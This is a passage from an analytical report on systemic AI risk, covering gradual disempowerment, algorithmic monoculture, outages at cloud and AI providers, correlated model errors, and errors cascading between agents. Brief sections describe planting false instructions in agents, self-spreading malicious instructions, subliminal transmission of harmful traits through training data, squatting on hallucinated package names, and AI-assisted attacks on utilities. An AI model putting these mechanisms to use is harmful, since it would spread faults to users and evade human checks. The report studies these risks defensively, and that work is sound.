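But r can also rise, because people respond to harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating the public as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, so there is little reason to expect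 every region to weaken at the same pace.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries and who says that society becomes less able to correct itself as damage accumulates. But no reform or protest in the 2040 scenario improves anything. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) has a similar weakness. It argues that lost livelihoods could polarise societies and lead to catastrophic transitions, and compares the effects to those of the industrial revolution. Industrialisation brought severe unrest, but the societies that went through it generally became richer and did not collapse for good.

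However, past recoveries are weak evidence about how societies will cope with AI. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since only the societies that recovered can look back on their recoveries. Adaptation can also be violent, and Jedlička expects that conflict between people who depend on AI and people who lose from it could itself cause major upheaval. A society might therefore react strongly to AI harms and still become less able to withstand the next shock.

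### The threshold and the final shock

Arnscheidt and colleagues explain thresholds by comparing society to a ball in a valley, where the valley's depth represents resilience. After a small push, the ball rolls back. If the valley becomes shallower, a weaker push can send the ball over the edge, and it keeps rolling down the other side. An observer cannot tell the valley's depth from the ball's position, so a society might look stable until shortly before it collapses.

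Years of calm may also be misleading, because a system's success in absorbing small shocks is little evidence of how it would handle a large one. Trade lets one region's surplus cover another's shortage, but, as in Watts's networks, links that absorb small shocks can also spread a large failure. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall and tied together. Tying them makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

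This shows that a threshold is possible in principle. Nobody has measured one for society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh leaves its value outside the scope of the paper. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and models tested against historical data, which would be needed to tell whether the proposed feedbacks are strong enough. Researchers have looked for early warning signs of tipping points in other systems, but according to Arnscheidt and colleagues, these signs have often been better for explaining past shifts than for predicting new ones.

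A catastrophe does not require a tipping point. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that even without one, several hazards occurring together can do more damage than they would separately. But without a tipping point, there is much less reason to expect a modest shock to cause a sudden collapse.

An unmeasured threshold also makes the theory very hard to refute. If society survives a shock, a supporter can say it has not yet reached the threshold, and if conditions improve, the supporter can call the improvement temporary. Kasirzadeh answers a related complaint, that the theory is too complex to be useful, by saying that attention to complexity would help researchers decide what to monitor. That is a reason to collect data, but it leaves open what result would count against the theory.

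A fair test would need a prediction made in advance. For example, supporters might predict that hospitals relying heavily on AI will take longer each year to recover from outages of similar size. If recovery times fell instead, that would be evidence against the third premise in at least one sector.

### Whether collapse would be permanent

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and people later built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but doesn't show that it would be permanent.

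Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that feedbacks could keep a ruined society poor, just as other feedbacks keep a healthy one stable. Industrialisation may have depended on easily obtained energy that people could use to obtain still more, but earlier generations would already have burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels. Isolated populations might also become too small to sustain themselves. On the other hand, survivors could salvage metal from abandoned cities instead of mining it. Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether humanity could recover, and they describe any reasoning about a world after collapse as necessarily speculative.

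The objection matters less for a global catastrophe, which does not have to be permanent. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global collapse as a rapid change after which the world system can no longer meet most people's basic material needs. That would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity, whether or not the survivors rebuilt. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the theory, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which does not require the collapse to be permanent.

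### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

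The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so tend to be less responsive to them. It also predicts that the losses will reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics, and the resulting laws could increase their profits. A government might respond by paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

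In the milder version, people remain comfortable but gradually lose influence, while the economy appears to thrive. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. That could kill enough people to count as a global catastrophe, and the authors think it could end in extinction.

Other writers sometimes merge this idea with Kasirzadeh's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" as a build-up of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its flowchart shows AI displacing workers until people cannot afford to live, with no critical event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative risks, though these could last for decades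 without a sudden breakdown.

Gradual disempowerment resembles a cascade in that a loss of human influence in one system makes losses in others more likely. It falls outside "cascading global catastrophe" because factories, markets and governments keep working, though for purposes that people no longer control. Kulveit and colleagues observe that in the past, institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they could not run without people. They fear that AI would remove this dependence on people and allow such institutions to last.

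## Dependence on the same few models and providers

Even a healthy society can suffer a sudden, widespread failure if most of its institutions depend on the same suppliers. Banks, hospitals, utilities and software companies increasingly use a handful of AI models, which run in data centres owned by a handful of companies. If a supplier's service goes down, all its customers lose it at once and notice within minutes. A model can also keep running but give all its users the same wrong answer, and that mistake can go unnoticed for weeks.

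### How the dependence arises

Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters. The small company that sells it probably did not train its own model. The program sends the text to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that model runs in the cloud, on rented computers in large data centres. Those computers need specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. The hospital may not know who these other suppliers are. A second hospital could pick a competing program and still end up with the same model.

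A cloud failure stops services immediately, while a halt in chip production would cause damage over months or years, because existing chips would keep running as companies struggled to replace them or add more.

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single pest. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave everyone worse off than if the firms had used their own, less consistent judgement. This happens because firms that share a system make their mistakes together.

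### One hundred firms and one model

Suppose 100 firms each run their own system, and each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that exactly k of them fail is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of 100. Now suppose all the firms use one model that has the same 1 per cent chance of failing. Either every firm fails or none does.

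| | 100 separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

A hundred failures at once can do far more harm than a hundred spread over a century, even though the average number per year is the same. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, unless its systems have failed too. The shared model will probably seem safer for a long time, because it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without a failure.

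If the firms were split equally between two models that fail independently, the chance that all of them fail would drop to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least half fail would rise to about 2 per cent.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the second, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

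Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different measure, one that adjusts for accuracy and considers the probability a model gives to each answer. Models may therefore become more alike as they improve.

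These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the chance that a second model will fail when the first one does. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and people might often choose the same ones too. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right answer count as sharing an error, which could explain part of the similarity among the best models.

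Newer studies have found the same pattern in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

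*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. It stayed about the same, at 0.78, when the analysis left out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

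n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For three models with r = 0.77, that comes to about 1.2. Even 100 such models would be worth only 1.3.

The paper's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people comes from earlier research, not a test on the same questions. Part of the correlation also arises because a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure may not hold for the newest models.

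Similar output can come from different reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seem to standardise the style and details of programmers' code while leaving their overall approaches varied. For instance, many more programmers now start their random-number generators with the arbitrary number 42. But the study also found a pattern in competitions where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard before a private one decides the result. When entries were more alike, their scores fell further as a group from the public leaderboard to the private one.

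### The case for a shared algorithm

Hiring is the usual example of harm from algorithmic monoculture, because an applicant whom one shared program rejects might be turned away everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have had no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent had none. Careful human recruiters would presumably also have rejected some of these people everywhere because they were unsuitable.

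In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the harm is smaller than critics suppose. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten will be left without work however the firms rank them. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the winner has taken a job. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that several equally good algorithms together contain more information than one. A single system that combined them could do at least as well, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it. The Colombian results suggest that a simple vote among the algorithms would not be enough.

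Their main argument works because an applicant's loss is someone else's gain. It does not apply when a model recommends the wrong drug dose in every hospital, because nobody gains from the error.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example so far of a worldwide failure from one supplier. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to computers running Falcon, its security program for Windows. According to the company's technical review, the file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when the program had only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Because Falcon loads early during start-up, many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because no earlier file had required Falcon to check the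 twenty-first item.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file, often after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. About 99 per cent of installations of the affected program were working again by 29 July, ten days later.

The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

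An AI company can likewise change a model for all its customers at once. Engineers first have to notice that something is wrong, but recovery should then be faster if the model runs in the company's own data centres, since they can restore the old version there without visiting anyone's computer.

### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted services including Slack and Snapchat. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* counts more than 1,000 affected companies and 4 million user reports. InfoQ (2025) traces the failure to a flaw in the automatic system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database. In rare cases, the timing of two of the system's processes could make them interfere with each other, leaving programs unable to find the database.

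The database was disrupted for less than three hours, from 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October until 02:40. But according to the technology blogger Vonng, who worked from Amazon's summary, customers could not start new virtual servers until about 10:36, and the equipment that shares traffic among servers had connection errors until 14:09. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours in total, or more than 15 by the measurements in ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The outage was a cascade inside Amazon and a common-cause failure for the companies that depended on it.

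Two more large outages followed within a month. According to the investment newsletter Konvoy (2026), a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud on 29 October. On 18 November, a faulty database update at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted services including X, Discord and OpenAI for about four hours. After a second global outage, Cloudflare started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to stop the same cause from disrupting its whole network again.

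A company can also depend on a provider indirectly, through a supplier's contract. In May 2026, an automatic process at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. IncidentHub reports that Railway's customers went offline too, although Google had taken no action against them.

The cost of individual outages is hard to establish. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a Splunk report, which estimates that the world's 2,000 largest public companies each lose an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages of all kinds. Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it has an interest in a high figure.

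### Three AI services fail on the same morning

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. ChatGPT's began at about 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three companies had reported fixes by 17:05. Outages at one AI company are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to fail together.

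The Claude and Grok outages may have shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its data centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, a SpaceX customer, pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. But Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' computers, and it blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier.

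ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes another suggestion, that people who could not use Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be shifted load, as in the North American blackout of 2003. ChatGPT failed about 80 minutes after Claude, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. None of the companies has confirmed a link, so the episode could have been a common-cause failure, a short cascade or a coincidence.

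### When the service keeps running but the answers get worse

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first began on 5 August by sending 0.8 per cent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of that model's requests. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

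Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints also seemed to contradict one another because the faults produced different symptoms on different computers. The company finished correcting the misrouting on its own service on 16 September, six weeks after the misrouting began.

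Most requests were unaffected, so this was far from every customer receiving the same wrong answer. Misrouting affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests made through Google's cloud. Running one model on several separate systems limited the damage in that case, but it would not have helped if the fault had been in the model itself.

### AI in power, water and telecoms

AI failures can do more harm when essential services depend on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can protect against the risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failed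 control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

The dependence runs both ways, according to the study. Electricity grids, transport and communications increasingly need AI, while AI needs telecoms to carry its data and electricity and water to run its data centres. If a storm cut power to a data centre running the software that helps grid operators restore power, the operators would work more slowly and the data centre would be without power for longer. A broken telecoms link could also slow the operators, even if the data centre had power.

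Backups can break such a loop, as they did in Korkali and colleagues' simulations. The data centre can have generators, and the grid can keep operators trained to work without the software. Pendleton and colleagues worry about losing those operators because they expect AI to gradually replace human workers.

The non-profit OpenMined lists several current uses of AI in utilities, including dashboards that help staff read data from control systems, software that manages electricity load in real time and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. Operators who still have the underlying readings would only be inconvenienced by losing a dashboard, but losing the software that adjusts the load could interrupt supply. Some of these tools are older forecasting programs, not generative AI, so the spread of AI in utilities does not by itself show how much they rely on language models.

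Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to build in resilience now, before reversing course becomes too expensive. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, also calls for stress tests to check whether a failure in one part of AI's own infrastructure would bring down the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the United States to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, partly because an attack on it could spread to many other industries. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the designation would make federal help available but that agencies could compete over which should lead.

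### Whether large providers are safer and switching is easy

Cloud companies argue, often correctly, that a central team of experts keeps computers running better than each customer's own staff could. Suppose moving to a shared provider cuts each firm's chance of failure from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. The expected number of failures among 100 firms falls from one a year to 0.1. But the chance that all 100 fail together is now 1 in 1,000 a year, because they all depend on the same provider. Before the move, if failures were independent, the chance of even ten or more firms failing in the same year was about 1 in 13 million. A regulator could therefore reasonably worry about the move even though each firm is right to make it.

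Recent experience fits this pattern. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that cloud services became more available in 2025, but the worst cases got worse. AI companies may still be less reliable than older cloud providers. Outage Roundup (2026) counted 388 incidents at Anthropic and 337 at OpenAI in the 12 months to February 2026, against 31 at Microsoft Azure. Those totals include minor problems, and companies differ in how readily they report them.

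Switching to another model is easy for some work. A programmer whose coding assistant stops can often open a competing one within minutes, and customers can set up software to switch automatically. After the September outages, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended such arrangements and fallback procedures in comments to ITPro. A hospital or bank needs more preparation, because instructions that work well with one model may produce errors with another, so staff need to test both.

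Other providers also need enough spare capacity to take on a failed provider's customers. Suppose three equally large providers each have 20 per cent spare capacity. If one fails and all its customers switch, each of the other two must handle 50 per cent more work than usual. If two fail, as Claude and Grok did before ChatGPT's trouble began, the third would have to do three times its normal work.

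Switching to another model offers little protection against shared mistakes, because customers have no reason to switch until someone notices the error, and the new model may repeat it. Checking important answers against a source other than a language model, such as a drug database or a pharmacist, is slower but less likely to reproduce the same mistake. Keeping staff who can do the work without AI helps with both mistakes and outages, but a firm has to pay for this even in years when nothing fails.

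## Errors that pass from one AI system to another

Two AI systems that share a model can make the same mistake without any contact between them. One system can also pick up a mistake by reading another's output, in which case AI itself spreads the cascade. Errors can travel in messages between agents, in AI-made data that developers use to train later models, and in AI-written code that other programmers reuse. A message arrives within seconds, whereas an error in training data may take months to reappear in a new model.

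### Messages between agents

Suppose one agent summarises suppliers' web pages and another uses the summary to plan a company's purchases. If the summary gives the price of a part as £40 instead of £400, the planning agent receives the wrong price with nothing to mark it as less reliable than the other figures. Unless the planning agent checks the supplier's page, the company may commit to ten times the spending it intended.

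The planner might also notice the odd price and correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a third possibility, that an agent receives a correct answer and wrongly overrides it. A longer chain of agents can therefore be either more or less accurate than a shorter one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, losing roughly 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers each time. Some of this decline is probably due to omission, since a humorous version can leave out facts without saying anything false.

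*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that chains of AI agents could reduce errors. Across three agents, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where 0 is best, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models were newer, but the task was different too. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and was asked to refine them. A model that is changing an article's style has much less reason to look for mistakes.

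Hammond and colleagues also describe tests in which malicious instructions spread themselves from agent to agent.

### How the layout of a group matters

A faulty agent tends to do the most harm in a one-way chain, where later agents see no alternative answer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems with two to five agents. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in chains, 10.5 per cent in groups of equals and 5.5 per cent in groups with an overseer. The researchers attribute the smaller fall in groups with an overseer to the overseer's access to several versions of the same answer. Performance fell most in programming (22.6 per cent), where one wrong line can break a program, and least in translation (4.7 per cent), where one poor word leaves most of the text intact.

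But an overseer is also a hub, so an error that starts there can reach every other agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems built around a central agent. An error planted in the central agent infected the whole group, while the infection rate for one planted in an outer agent was about 10 per cent in one system and 16 per cent in the other.

They also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used systems, placing it in the first agent's standing instructions, which the agent had good reason to trust. In five of the systems the error reached every agent, even though some of those systems had designated reviewers. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually failed to reach the final product, although in one combination of system and task it reached it in 47 per cent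 of runs. Agents do not seem to accept every claim they receive, but a source they treat as authoritative can badly mislead them.

An error that every agent reads at the start may matter more than one that spreads between them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent layouts on questions that require facts from several documents. False information given to a single agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The shared error is mainly a common-cause failure. The largest model was the most accurate without the error but still lost 21 to 33 points.

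*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and layouts. Relative to a single agent, groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and groups with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. But the independent agents exchanged no messages, so the 17.2 figure cannot measure how errors spread from one agent to another. Once the researchers accounted for other differences, amplification did not significantly predict whether a group completed its task. Coordinated groups succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as single agents.

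### When an error keeps spreading

Suppose each agent sends its output to five others, and each recipient takes over an error 30 per cent of the time. The branching ratio is then

R = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

If the recipients act independently, about 32 per cent of chains still die out by luck.

If a check on each message catches half of the errors, R falls to 0.75, and the average chain contains 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 failures, including the first. Even a mediocre check can make a large difference, because it only has to catch more than a third of the errors to bring R below 1. If each agent sent its output to ten others, the check would have to catch more than two-thirds of them.

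This assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught at each check. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents might always catch some errors and always miss others. If it always missed the same half, those errors would still spread at R = 1.5, as though there were no check.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran a similar experiment with six agents, all copies of the model grok-4.3. They gave one agent a false answer, and on average a third of the agents that received it adopted it. An agent with two neighbours therefore passed the error to an average of 0.67 others, one with four to 1.33, and one with five to 1.67.

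In the fully connected group, the error stopped spreading after one step, even though an R of 1.67 should let it multiply. Each agent had its own source of information with a stated reliability, and it accepted a neighbour's answer only if the neighbour's source was rated higher. Only two of the six agents had sources rated low enough for them to accept the error, so it stopped spreading once they had switched. Niu and colleagues call this a controlled test of instruction-following, so the one-third figure does not show how often agents accept one another's errors in ordinary work.

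Connections also help agents correct one another. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent that is right 65 per cent of the time on its own needs answers from 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time, if their errors are independent. But in a simulated group of 32 agents, raising the number of neighbours per agent from 16 to 30 increased the chance of an error reaching at least seven agents from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Extra links would not change R, however, if each agent had a fixed amount of influence to divide among its neighbours.

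### What checking can do

Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct those messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, this recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance.

Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate check that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed facts. It sends contradictory claims back for correction and can look up uncertain ones in outside sources. If an agent keeps repeating a rejected claim, the check deletes the claim from the message. The check kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. Correcting an error early also reduced the work that relied on it, from almost four rounds when the correction came at the sixth step to one when it came at the second.

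Finding where an error began is harder, because the agents that received it may look faulty too. Yu and colleagues estimated how much of each agent's decline came from the agents before it and subtracted that part. Their method identified the true source in 77 per cent of tests, compared with 43 per cent for a method that used only each agent's own change.

### AI-made data in later models

Text that a model writes can end up on the web, where developers collect it to train another model. Developers also produce synthetic data like this on purpose, often because they need more examples of a particular task. The European Union's AI Act includes models "training other models" in its list of possible systemic risks, a list that Uuk and colleagues reproduce.

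The best-known warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse. Rare facts and phrases disappear first because a limited sample may miss them, and the next model then can't learn them.

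A bell curve shows the effect in its simplest form. Draw n numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from that, and so on. If each fit uses the average squared distance from the sample's mean as its variance, a measure of spread, the expected variance after g generations is

V(g) = V(0) × (1 − 1/n)ᵍ.

With 100 numbers per generation, only about 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

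In this example, each generation throws away all the earlier data, which developers have no need to do. Even in the 2024 experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. In their simple statistical model, the error after n generations is

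E(n) = E(1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's, however many generations follow. If each generation's data instead replaces the previous generation's, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's and grows without limit.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring, showing that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, because an error can stop shrinking without growing forever. Together they suggest that complete collapse is avoidable, but mixing in real data does not prevent every loss in performance. Errors also spread through training data slowly enough for developers to test a new model before they release it.

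Those tests might miss some inherited traits. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another test, they used numbers written by a model that earlier training had made harmful. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the copy trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions.

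Because the copies start with the same internal settings, learning to imitate one kind of output can also make them more alike in other ways. The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different origins. A fault is therefore unlikely to spread this way from one company's models to another's, but it is a real concern when a developer uses one version of a model to train another from the same base. Reading the data for harmful content would not be enough to catch the fault.

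### AI-written code that others reuse

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download. If an AI assistant writes a faulty function and a programmer publishes it in a package, every program that loads the package inherits the fault. This is a common-cause failure. The fault becomes contagious if another assistant copies the function into a new package that other programs use.

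Assistants also recommend software packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Nearly 20 per cent of the packages the models named were invented. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names came up every time. An invented name usually just causes an error message, but it becomes dangerous if someone publishes a harmful package under that name before other people try to install it.

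As a test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty, harmless software package in 2024 under a name that chatbots kept inventing. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba recommended it in installation instructions. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido reported that another invented name had spread to more than 200 code repositories through AI-written instructions for coding agents. Both errors spread outside the laboratory, though people helped spread them by copying files and instructions.

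### Laboratory groups and agents in use

Most of the experiments used fewer than ten agents, a fixed layout and no human supervisor. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, described more cautious use of agents in production. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which cites the survey, 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Regular human review could stop many of the cascades seen in laboratories if reviewers have time to check the work properly.

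Those figures are about a year old. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes AI as moving from producing information to supporting decisions and carrying out tasks, so agents may now have more freedom than the survey found.

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, gives some evidence of how a much larger and less controlled group behaves. Some themes spread widely there, including a mock religion called "Crustafarianism", but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that public records cannot show how much of this came from human prompting. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to do something were common, and that potentially risky ones were more likely to draw objections. The study covered what agents wrote but not which tools they used, so it could not establish whether any of them followed the risky instructions.

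Neither Moltbook nor the invented packages shows an ordinary error passing through agents at several organisations and causing serious damage. Such a case could go unreported. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

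## AI-driven cyberattacks and the failure of essential services

Cyberattackers look for weak points deliberately, whereas errors spread between AI systems by accident. Some attackers target electricity, water, food or hospitals. An attack usually begins with a software flaw or a stolen password. To cause a lasting shortage, the attacker must then reach the machines that do the physical work and keep them out of action until stocks and backup supplies run out.

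### From a software flaw to a lost service

AI helps attackers most with the early steps, which take place entirely on computers.

| Step | What AI changes | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | The search costs less and takes less skill, so more people can attempt it | Owners can fix the flaw or take the equipment off the internet |
| Getting in | Agents can try many targets at once and adapt when an attempt fails | Separate networks, and logins that need a physical key |
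| Taking over machinery | A model can explain unfamiliar equipment | Differences between sites, and mechanical safety devices |
| Keeping the service down | An agent may find a new way in after staff remove it | Manual controls, spare equipment and stored supplies |

Manual controls have limited the damage from past cyberattacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The electricity companies sent staff to close switches at the substations by hand and restored power within about six hours. In November 2023, an attack disabled equipment at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the station by hand, and customers kept their water. Both recoveries depended on staff who could work without the computers. Pendleton and colleagues fear that utilities will lose such staff as AI takes over their jobs.

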